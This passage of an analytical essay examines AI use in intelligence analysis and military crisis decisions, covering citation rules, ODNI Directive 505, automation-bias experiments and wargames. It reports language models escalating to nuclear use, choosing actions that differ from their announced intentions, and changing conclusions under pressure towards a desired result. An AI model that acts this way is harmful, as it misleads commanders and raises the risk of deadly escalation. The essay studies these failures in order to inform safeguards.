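The CIA's planned assistant could find the faults in the top half of the table by comparing the draft only with the standards. A language model could then correct them in seconds by adding citations, moving "high confidence" to its own sentence and mentioning a water main. The corrected draft would look much better but could still be wrong about the trucks. That error might even be harder to catch, because the draft would lack the clumsy features that make reviewers suspicious.

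A paragraph that met the standards in substance might read:

> A satellite photograph shows six long trucks under canvas near the shore. In an intercepted call, a clerk at the brigade's supply office ordered twelve "tubes", a word that can also mean pipes. An informant's report of missiles comes from the same office, so it adds little. We judge that a missile deployment is likely. Trenches or welding equipment along the road would suggest a water main instead.

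A model could also have written this version, but only if somebody had given it the original word and the informant's history. The admiral would learn from this version what to photograph next.

### How to cite a machine

In December 2024 ODNI issued ICS 206-01, a standard for citing public, commercial and open-source information. This version is the first to cover AI. Federal News Network reports that it applies to machine-made classifications as well as text from generative AI, and urges agencies to limit the sharing of "unevaluated" open-source data. ODNI had kept the 2017 version from the public, but this one is unclassified, so companies and universities can use it too.

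Pangea Research, which publishes guidance for open-source investigators, advises analysts to cite an AI tool in enough detail for readers to judge its contribution. The citation should include the version and prompt for a language model, or the accuracy rate and the score above which the analyst accepted a match for object-recognition software. If a data company has repackaged someone else's information, the analyst should also state who created it and what the company changed.

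Citing the prompt is particularly useful. A reader who sees that an analyst asked "What is this ship carrying?" can give the answer more weight than if the analyst had asked "What evidence is there that this ship is carrying nuclear parts?" Babel Street, which sells tools for open-source research, reproduces a sample citation in which the prompt tells the model to include citations from *National Geographic*. This shows the reader where the references came from, but the reader still has to open them to check that they exist and support the text.

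Treating an AI tool as a source can also make a report look better supported than it is. An informant may know something that nobody else does, but a model that interprets a photograph and a telephone call adds no new evidence. A report that cites the photograph, the call and the model's analysis appears to have three sources when it has two. Listing the model under the evidence it processed would make readers less likely to count it as a separate source.

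Analysts must keep a record of a fast-changing online source for at least a year if it helped shape a report's conclusions. That minimum might be too short for investigating a serious mistake. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) retracted or substantially revised 19 of its products after an outside board reviewed hundreds from the previous ten years. If an agency kept its chatbot records for only a year, such a review could not establish what its analysts had asked the chatbot.

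The citation standard was 16 months old when Ellis spoke, yet he said analysts were still experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite findings from AI. The Cipher Brief lists open questions such as how much confidence a machine-generated insight deserves and how to separate what the software combined from what a person judged. The standard covers open and commercial sources. The same questions arise when a model reads secret intercepts, and the report's reader may not have permission to open the originals.

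### Directive 505 and its exceptions

ODNI addressed AI as a whole in Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which was signed on 17 January 2025 and later amended. Under the directive, intelligence staff remain responsible for any analysis or decision that draws on AI, and they must be able to challenge, reject or replace a machine's finding. Agencies must audit their AI systems periodically, test them for unexpected changes in performance, and enter each model in a shared register.

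The directive also makes something like NGA's label a general requirement. Agencies must tell recipients, for instance with a watermark, when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive. This would cover an analyst's report that repeats a machine's identification of six launchers. The requirement is less clear for a report whose author wrote every word after a chatbot suggested the main argument, because the directive does not define "substantially".

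An agency may leave out the notice for operational or security reasons, or to protect its sources and methods. That may be sensible when the use of a particular model is secret, but the readers of the most secret reports could be the least likely to know that a machine wrote them. The requirement also does not cover free public chatbots that an agency has not modified and that staff use on the same terms as everyone else. Agencies may waive some minimum safeguards, but they must normally report each waiver within three days. They must keep data traceable from a system's inputs to its outputs "to the maximum extent practicable", which allows for systems that cannot do this well.

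The rule may not have applied to the analyst behind the report on the Chinese ship, because Special Operations Command is a military command and not one of the 18 intelligence agencies.

Someone who signs ten drafts a day is legally responsible for all of them, but under the scrutiny model in the opening section, a reviewer can catch little in six minutes. None of these directives sets a minimum review time or a maximum number of reports per reviewer.

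### Arguments among practitioners

The CIA's journal, Studies in Intelligence (2026), has published conflicting views on how deeply AI changes an analyst's work. According to one view in its June issue, earlier technology mostly changed what went into analysis, by supplying more pictures and faster searches, while people still did the reasoning. Generative AI, in this view, also suggests hypotheses and frames the problem, so it helps produce the reasoning itself. It can do this at every step, which means an early suggestion may affect which evidence the analyst looks for next.

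This makes the label harder to apply. A watermark can identify a paragraph that a machine wrote, but not an explanation that the analyst never considered because the chatbot had offered three others. If hundreds of analysts use the same model, they may also settle on the same conventional interpretation. Colleagues and textbooks influence analysts too, but analysts in different offices have different colleagues. Proposed remedies include disclosing the prompts, using several models along with human judgement, and keeping logs so that investigators can find out how AI contributed to a mistake.

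In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that digital platforms reward work that is fast and easy to read, and so gradually make deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain, without anyone having to intend it. Suppose one analyst posts a clean paragraph on the trucks within an hour, while another waits a day for the original recording. The first analyst gets the readers and perhaps the promotion, even if the paragraph turns out to be right only by luck. After a few years, the office will have more people who work this way.

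Edmondson thinks these pressures rarely show up as immediate errors, which makes his argument difficult to test. An agency could keep a steady error rate on routine questions while losing the ability to handle an unfamiliar one. He wants analysts to explicitly choose what he calls posture. For the trucks, that might mean marking the fast paragraph as a first reading and giving a date for the considered one.

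In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, sees more danger in moving slowly. He wants to rebuild the whole craft of intelligence around software, with new investments and policies to support it. He warns that without radical change, the intelligence agencies could become obsolete before they notice. A commander who can get a decent answer from a commercial model in a minute may stop waiting two days for an official one. The model's answer would have no tradecraft behind it, so a slow agency does not necessarily make decisions more careful.

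Proposals of this kind depend on what the software can do. Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, from the CIA's digital directorate, acknowledged in *Emergent Intelligence* (2025) that their concepts relied heavily on substantial advances in AI.

Martin, a counterintelligence analyst who writes under a pen name, offers a way to connect these arguments. If decision-makers delegate observing and interpreting to an intelligence service, then an analyst who asks a model to interpret the evidence delegates part of that work again. The admiral chose to rely on the analysts and knows roughly how they work, but he did not choose the model and may not know it exists. A second delegation can be reasonable, since analysts already rely on linguists and engineers whose work they could not do themselves. But they usually know which linguists are careful and can call them. To judge a model, they would need a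 record of how often it is right on the kind of question they are asking.

Edmondson and Schlickenmaier could both be right, because they are worried about different failures. The practical question is which work to speed up. Finding every earlier mention of the coastal brigade is safe to automate if the analyst can open the documents. It is harder to justify automating the judgment that the brigade is preparing to fire in order to save an hour, at least while the admiral still has five days.

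### Training analysts who no longer write first drafts

Junior analysts have traditionally learned by writing drafts that senior colleagues then criticised in detail. A new analyst reporting on the missile trucks would have written "missile transporters", had an uncomfortable conversation about where that phrase came from, and probably never made the mistake again. If a model writes the draft and another program corrects it, the agency gets its paragraph sooner, but no analyst learns from the mistake. Practitioners also worry that juniors who take their questions to a chatbot will have fewer of the conversations with mentors that help them learn to reason and develop judgement.

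Whitworth wants NGA's most experienced people to act as "coaches and mentors" to its models, and mentioned some with more than 40 years of service. These people learned to read pictures by reading a great many of them. If software takes over the routine pictures, the agency will need another way to train experts, and it would not notice the shortage until the current ones had retired.

Formal training can fill part of the gap. Agencies must train analysts in Directive 203's standards every year, and Directive 505 calls for basic instruction in AI. In *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, Ellison argues for teaching analysts AI literacy. Analysts can learn in a course that models invent facts, but they need practice with real files to sense when a particular sentence is too neat.

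AI could also give junior analysts more practice than they used to get. A busy senior analyst might comment on one draft a week, while a program could criticise five a day and supply old cases with known outcomes. An agency could have juniors write their own judgement before they see the machine's. This would take them some time, but it would keep up their skills and give the reviewer an independent second opinion.

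Officials have not presented AI as a reason to cut staff. Whitworth said that his agency was "not fearful" about machines replacing people. According to MeriTalk, Ellis said in September 2026 that he wanted the CIA's workforce in five years to be "elite", "minimal" and more technical. He said it needed to be more technical because of competition with China and the growing speed of cyber operations, but he did not link "minimal" to AI. He also said that the CIA was meeting all its hiring goals and taking on its largest class of operations officers in 20 years. Operations officers recruit and run spies, so the size of that class does not show whether the agency is hiring fewer analysts.

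A smaller workforce that manages teams of AI agents would leave fewer people to review more output, much as the targeting cell shrank in the Maven exercises. Ellis may mean something else, such as fewer administrators. The most useful figure would be the number of experienced analysts per report issued, which the CIA doesn't publish.

### Better tradecraft for a few dollars

Analysts skip many recommended methods because they take too long. Directive 203 calls for alternative explanations, but an analyst on a deadline may add one sentence about a single alternative and move on. The proper method is to list every plausible explanation and check how well each piece of evidence fits each one. With five explanations and 40 pieces of evidence, that means 200 comparisons, which would take a person over three hours at a minute each. A model can produce a first version for a few dollars at most,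 and the analyst can spend the time on the few comparisons that matter.

In the missile example, such a grid would show that trucks under canvas fit both missiles and pipes, so the photograph does little to help the analyst choose between them. Trenches would fit only the pipes, so the analyst would know to ask the satellite operators to look for them. People often instead collect more evidence that fits their favourite explanation, without noticing that it fits the others just as well.

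Software can also test how much a conclusion depends on any single piece of evidence. It removes one piece, writes the assessment again, and repeats this for each of the 40 pieces. No agency would have paid an analyst to write the same report 40 times, but at the 48 cents a report calculated earlier, the whole test would cost about $19.

The test can mislead if several items came from the same source. If the software removed only the telephone call, the caption and the informant would still point to missiles, and the conclusion would appear to rest on solid evidence. The software would have to remove everything that came from the brigade's supply office, which it can do only if the agency has recorded where each item came from. Cheap rewriting of reports therefore makes these records more valuable. It also gives the agency a reason to keep them, since analysts would get something useful in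 return for filling them in.

The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* goes further and proposes treating the process of assessment, more than the finished report, as an agency's product. It predicts that AI will make the accuracy of analysis measurable, and therefore improvable, "for the first time in history". That is too strong, since American intelligence agencies were already funding forecasting tournaments in the 2010s in which researchers scored people's predictions. But cheap analysis would make such scoring much easier. Suppose an office's judgements come true 70% of the time when it writes "likely". If only 20 of them have known outcomes, luck alone could put the measured figure anywhere from about 50% to 90%. With 2,000, the range narrows to about 68% to 72%, and a manager could tell a well-calibrated model from an overconfident one.

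The calculation assumes that the 2,000 questions are independent. If they all concern one war, a single misjudgement about its leaders could cause errors on hundreds of them. Some important questions, such as whether an attack was deterred, also never get a clear answer.

The article also predicts that handling sources and making judgements will merge into a single operation. That could save a lot of time, but it is hard to reconcile with Directive 203, which requires that a reader be able to tell evidence from judgement. The phrase "missile transporters" in the first machine-written paragraph above mixed the two. A system could do both jobs at once and still record them separately, and an agency should insist on separate records before buying a system. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* favours modernising tradecraft while keeping its rigour, on the grounds that others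 may compete on speed, scale and profit.

Reviewing every draft is perhaps the most attractive use. Directive 203 already requires agencies to evaluate their products against the standards, but reviewers usually check only a selection, after readers have received it. In February the CIA withdrew or revised 19 products that it had issued over ten years, and people had presumably reviewed each one at the time. A machine could have flagged possible problems in every draft before the CIA issued it.

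The same episode suggests a risk in automatic review. The CIA said the products had failed its tradecraft standards and had not been independent of political considerations. The board that identified them advises the president, who appoints its members, so its own idea of bias may be open to dispute. A human reviewer with a mistaken idea of bias affects only the drafts that person reads, but if officials wrote the same idea into the instructions for an automatic reviewer, it would affect every draft in the agency on the same day. Analysts would therefore need to be able to read those instructions and overrule the reviewer's objections.

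### Evidence on machine checkers

Neither Whitworth nor Ellis gave figures on how often the machine-written products were wrong or how many mistakes an AI reviewer caught. The armed forces have gone further in trying AI on staff work. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) begins with an AI system at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada that was assigned in 2025 to build courses of action, the options from which a commander chooses. Success at that task would be only indirect evidence about AI's work on intelligence, because experienced officers can judge within minutes whether aircraft have enough fuel for a plan but cannot judge as quickly whether a foreign brigade intends to fire.

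An agency could test machine review without waiting years to see how events turn out. It could take old assessments whose sources are well understood and plant errors in them, such as an exaggerated probability, a caption that claims more than its picture shows, or a second source that only repeats the first. It could then compare reviewers working alone, reviewers working with an AI checker, and the checker working by itself. With 200 planted errors for each group, the agency could reliably distinguish a 90% catch rate from an 80% one, but with 50 the difference could easily be due to chance.

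The errors would have to be of several kinds, because an average score could mislead. A checker that found every misplaced "high confidence" but no mistranslations might score well and still miss the mistranslation that leads to a missile strike on a water main. The agency should also count false objections and the minutes people spend on them. It should run the test twice, once with only the finished draft and once with the recordings and photographs behind it, because the second version costs more to build but is the only one that could have caught the missile truck error.

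## Experiments on trust in machines and on escalation

Researchers have already run simpler tests in which they deliberately gave people wrong advice and counted how many followed it. In other experiments, language models played national leaders in a crisis and often used nuclear weapons. Neither kind quite matches a real headquarters, where people read a machine's report and then decide for themselves.

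### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. The participants came in equal numbers from the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had ten or seven seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the person could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether its advice was right.

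When the adviser was an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate how well they understand it. People who were less skilled at the task also changed their answers more often, over 25% of the time for those who got every practice aircraft wrong and 18% for those who got every one right.

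Changing an answer was sometimes the right choice, though, because the AI was correct about half the time. The expert end of the curve is also uncertain, because only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The table covers the easier rounds with an AI adviser, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

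| Measure | General public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong advice, estimated share of rounds with wrong advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch after correct advice, share of all these rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice. They also did better in practice, getting 77% of aircraft right compared with the public's 52%, which is little better than chance. The difference in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. Military training may explain it, but so may experience with chatbots, because the public took the test in 2022, when far fewer people had used one.

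Kahn and her co-authors read the last row as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. The figure probably overstates this tendency, because it seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and 44% of those rounds had an AI adviser, so there should have been about 519 easier rounds with AI advice. The researchers counted 516, about as many as if they had excluded none.

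The cadets also changed their answers more often for a well-tested adviser (8.5% of the time) than for one still in training (4.6%), while the young members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. So officers might use a machine-made picture differently if NGA's label gave an error rate, which the agency's published descriptions of the label don't include.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, found that they gave more weight to AI advice under time pressure, which probably made wrong advice more harmful. But time pressure also hurt their performance less when they had the AI than when they didn't, and automation bias did not appear to be their main problem.

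None of these experiments reproduced an office that handles 600 reports a day. Kahn and her co-authors cite an earlier review that found people made more automation-bias errors when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has approved 500 good drafts in a row has little reason to expect a bad one. Better software would produce fewer errors, but reviewers might catch a smaller share of them.

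In an experiment with 308 participants, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when they could see sources or when the accompanying explanation contradicted itself. Such contradictions warn readers of errors, but AI can remove them when it tidies up a draft.

### Language models as national leaders

Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). In each simulation, one model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 days. Each country chose from 27 actions, which the researchers scored from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear attack (Elbaum and Panter, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, 2025). All five models escalated at first. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms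 Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common, and that violent or nuclear ones were rare.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with more than 100 national security experts in a game about a crisis between the United States and China. Models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended on whether they simulated a discussion among the players or only stated a team's decision. The simulated players hardly interacted, although argument is one of the main reasons to have a team.

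Both studies are now out of date, since newer models can keep track of a much longer crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, both sides moved at the same time. Each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing one side's action with a more violent one, and only that side was told it was an accident.

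At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Two of those times, it was GPT-5.2, which had chosen a less extreme action before the accident rule raised it to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender, even when it was losing badly.

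Deadlines changed the results most. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75% of the time. No scenario was run both with and without a deadline, so Payne could not completely separate the deadline's effect from that of the scenario's story.

Gemini also discounted a correct warning sign, as several of the leaders Betts studied had done. Just before GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear attack in one game, Gemini wrote that its opponent's habit of "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, but it then predicted only a threat.

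### What the players were told to do

Experiments at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, produced much less escalation (League and Dawson, 2026, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*). AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, set their own goals, and described their moves in their own words. The countries avoided war, and avoided it again after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after the researchers instructed the one with the new weapons to settle the dispute on its own terms.

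League and Dawson suspect that an instruction to win causes much of the escalation in such games. However, they ran each version only a few times, and their players also lacked the fixed menu of actions that Payne's had. They estimate that a few hundred runs with one model could separate these causes.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) points instead to the models' training data. Most published writing on nuclear strategy is about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to deter attack. Officials' private doubts seldom reach the public, so models learn little from them. The two explanations are compatible, because a model that has to win may draw on what strategists have written about winning.

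Small changes in wording can affect a model's advice as much as the goal does. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a country on whether to launch a nuclear strike against a rival that could not retaliate. Five of them recommended a strike in nearly every condition. With its side already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a strike in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. The rate rose to 93% when the English prompt also told it to reason entirely in English, and was 37% when the same prompt had it reason in Japanese.

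*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used short multiple-choice questions instead of long games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, and eight models answered every version of each one five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose a nuclear attack in less than 2% of its answers and a nuclear threat in 8% to 22%. On average, the models chose a nuclear attack or threat in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The benchmark has no answers from human experts to the same questions, so nobody can tell which of these rates is too high.

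The gap between 2% and Payne's 95% is smaller than it looks. His two-player games averaged almost 16 turns, so each included about 31 choices. If every choice had a 2% chance of being a nuclear attack, 47% of games would include at least one. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the instruction to win, the deadlines, and opponents who were escalating too.

### When people make the decision

Panda and Reddie object that games between models provide data about models, not about crises that people manage. League and Dawson reply that people and AI will probably make future decisions together, so researchers need to know both what the AI advises and how far people adopt it. The aircraft experiments measured how people use advice, and the crisis games measured what models choose. Multiplying the two rates would not give a useful figure for the whole staff, because cadets could check an aircraft's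 wings in seconds, while an officer considering a nuclear threat would consult many other people.

People may also resist a machine's recommendations more than its factual reports. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that participants liked a chatbot's advice more than another person's, but neither kind of advice changed what they did when the choice had real consequences. Those participants already had their own preferences, as an admiral does about whether to start a fight. But the admiral usually has no independent knowledge of what is on the coast road. He might reject a program's advice to attack the trucks, yet accept its report that they are carrying missiles and then order the attack himself.

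Games in which a model plays a leader therefore miss the most likely route to a mistake. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) is closer to an analyst's job because it asked models to assess the war with Iran as it unfolded. They tended to rate a nuclear detonation as highly unlikely and nuclear threats as plausible, which is much calmer than their behaviour in Payne's games. But Gemini 3.1 Flash seemed to exaggerate the chance that Iran would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited the diplomatic harm Iran would suffer by leaving, so a staff that consulted only Gemini would have received the more alarming view.

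The way a staff phrases a question can also distort the answer. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested fourteen models on data analysis and found that the most accurate were often the most likely to change their conclusions under pressure towards a particular result. If a commander wants to hear that the trucks carry missiles, and the staff word their question to suit, the most accurate model might be the most likely to give that answer.

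Asking a model the same question several times is cheap and reveals some of the problem. Jensen and his co-authors found that a model's five answers to the same escalation question all matched on only 43% of the questions, and that 24% of the questions drew both nuclear and non-nuclear answers from the same model. An officer who asked only once would not see this variation. But repetition exposes only random variation, not a consistent bias. League and Dawson compare such a bias to a butcher's thumb on the scale, because weighing the steak a hundred times would give a precise but wrong weight.

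### How a false report can make itself true

Suppose software wrongly reports that the coastal brigade has moved missiles to the shore, and the admiral sends two destroyers closer. The brigade was only laying a water main, but its commander sees the destroyers and moves his missile launchers out of their barracks. The next satellite picture shows launchers on the coast road, so the first report now looks correct, and the admiral has good reason to trust the software more.

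Each side in this example reacts sensibly to what it can see, but the brigade's commander cannot see the report that brought the destroyers. The accidents in Payne's games worked similarly. They occurred in 86% of the games, and the other side could not tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

Faster decisions leave less time to discover the mistake. Breaking Defense reports that AI tools made a command staff's decisions seven times faster in a wargame in Las Vegas, according to the US Air Force. If the admiral's staff used to need seven hours and now needs one, the destroyers may sail six hours earlier, and somebody might have found the water pipes in those six hours. The brigade's commander may also hurry his own decision if he knows how fast the admiral's staff works.

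Allies can spread the error further if they use the same model, because two headquarters may report the same mistake and seem to confirm each other. Buying different models helps with some questions more than others. In the nuclear benchmark, 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly on how far to escalate, but no pair differed significantly on whether a country should seek nuclear weapons, where nearly every answer was no.

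Rivals can also flood each other with false signals. At the commercial prices given earlier, writing a thousand fake messages of 200 tokens each would cost about $8. Checking them at six minutes each would take an analyst 100 hours. A government seldom wants to look ready to attack, since that invites the other side to attack first, so it is more likely to fake innocent messages to hide a real move, or to send so many contradictory ones that the listeners cannot keep up. But a third country that would benefit from a war has a reason to make one of the rivals look ready to attack.

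If both sides expect fakes, they may also stop believing genuine reassurance. The brigade could explain its pipes in an open radio message, and the admiral might assume that a machine had written it. This danger follows from incentives, but none of the experiments tested it directly. In Payne's games, however, Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time, and its opponents rated it not credible in 21% of their judgements, compared with 8% for Claude.

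### Ten thousand alarms

Suppose that each false alarm has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly passing every check, so that somebody acts on it. If the alarms are independent, the chance that at least one of N alarms gets through in a year is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ᴺ.

| False alarms a year | Chance that each gets through | Chance of at least one a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
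| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |

A country with 100 alarms a year would average one failure a century, while a country with 10,000 would average one a year. A failure might lead only to a pointless search of a cargo ship. If one failure in 50 led to serious fighting, a country with 10,000 alarms a year would face a yearly risk of serious fighting of about 2%.

NORAD's officers held 3,850 missile display conferences in eighteen months without mistaking any for a real attack. That record offers little reassurance, because even if each conference had carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, the officers would have had a 68% chance of getting through the period safely.

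Real alarms are not independent, which can lower or raise the risk. If the 10,000 alarms are really 100 events, each producing 100 versions of the same report that pass or fail together, the yearly risk falls from 63% to 1%. But when a false alarm does get through, 100 wrong reports arrive at once, and a commander who sees them agree may act with much more confidence.

The checks can also fail together, which is a worse problem. The figure of 1 in 10,000 might come from four independent checks that each miss one false alarm in ten. Suppose, though, that 1% of false alarms contain a mistake that none of the four can detect, such as a mistranslated word. The chance that a false alarm gets through is then about 1 in 99. At that rate, 100 false alarms a year carry a 64% risk that at least one gets through, about the same risk as 10,000 a year would carry if the checks were independent.

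Crises combine these problems, since more alarms arrive while tired people check each one less carefully. If 100 alarms arrive in one crisis week and each is ten times as likely as usual to get past the people checking it, the chance that at least one does is 9.5%, the same as over ten ordinary years with 100 alarms each. None of NORAD's serious false alarms came in such a week.

### The case that cheap analysis prevents wars

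Elbaum and Panter, writing at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argue that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They reran a version of the Rivera game with a small model from Mistral, a French company. When they told the model to write privately, before each move, about ways to reduce risk, its average escalation score fell by 57%, and nuclear actions fell from about six in ten simulations to none. Making the model's output less random, without that instruction, cut the score by 48%.

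The experiment tested one small model in one imaginary world, and even the best versions became more aggressive over the 14 days. Still, the result supports the suspicion that the instructions cause much of the escalation. It also shows that a staff could reduce escalation with almost no effort by changing the instructions.

A stronger version of their case is that good analysis helps people understand a rival they would otherwise misjudge. Elbaum and Panter expect models to read more material than people can and to help predict an adversary's moves. Panda and Reddie, who are sceptical of games between models, suggest that a model could help human players think through an opponent's likely responses. Before the destroyers sail, the admiral's staff could ask a model how the ships' approach would look from the north shore. Perroots did something similar without software in 1983, when he advised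 against answering the Soviet alert with an American one.

Whether models do this well is less certain. In one of Payne's games, Claude identified the risk that each side would mistake the other's defensive preparations for a first strike, and it de-escalated. In another, it described a dangerous spiral and then escalated sharply. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier. A model that repeats history this way would be a poor guide to a new crisis. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), which tested an AI adversary in a wargame about NATO and the Arctic, concluded that users need to be able to see the logic behind the AI's decisions.

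Faster analysis can also leave more time to check the evidence. If the admiral's staff finishes in one hour instead of seven, he can use the other six to get another photograph or have somebody listen to the original recording. Saving time can therefore make a crisis safer or more dangerous. The admiral has five days, so he has little reason to act early, but a commander who expects missiles in ten minutes may have no choice but to act right away.

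Cheap checks could also offset the growth in alarms. Two more independent checks, each catching 90% of the false alarms that reach it, would reduce the chance of failure for each alarm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. With 10,000 alarms a year, the yearly risk would return to 1%. At the 57 cents calculated earlier for a check by a rival company's model, this would cost about $11,000 a year, less than a fifth of an analyst's salary. Making the checks independent would still be the hard part.

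Perhaps the best argument is that software can read all the evidence that nobody reads now. Analysts who are short of time open the alarming items first, so a call in which a clerk complains about a leaking water main may wait for weeks, even though it would settle the question of the trucks. An agency could also ask the software specifically for evidence that no attack is coming. The KGB's Centre never asked its stations for such evidence during Operation RYaN.

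The people in charge would still have to believe the reassuring answer. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and her co-authors, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. They already had the right answer, so more analysis would not have helped. Knowing more about how often the system was right might have helped, because the cadets at West Point gave more weight to an adviser that had passed extensive testing.
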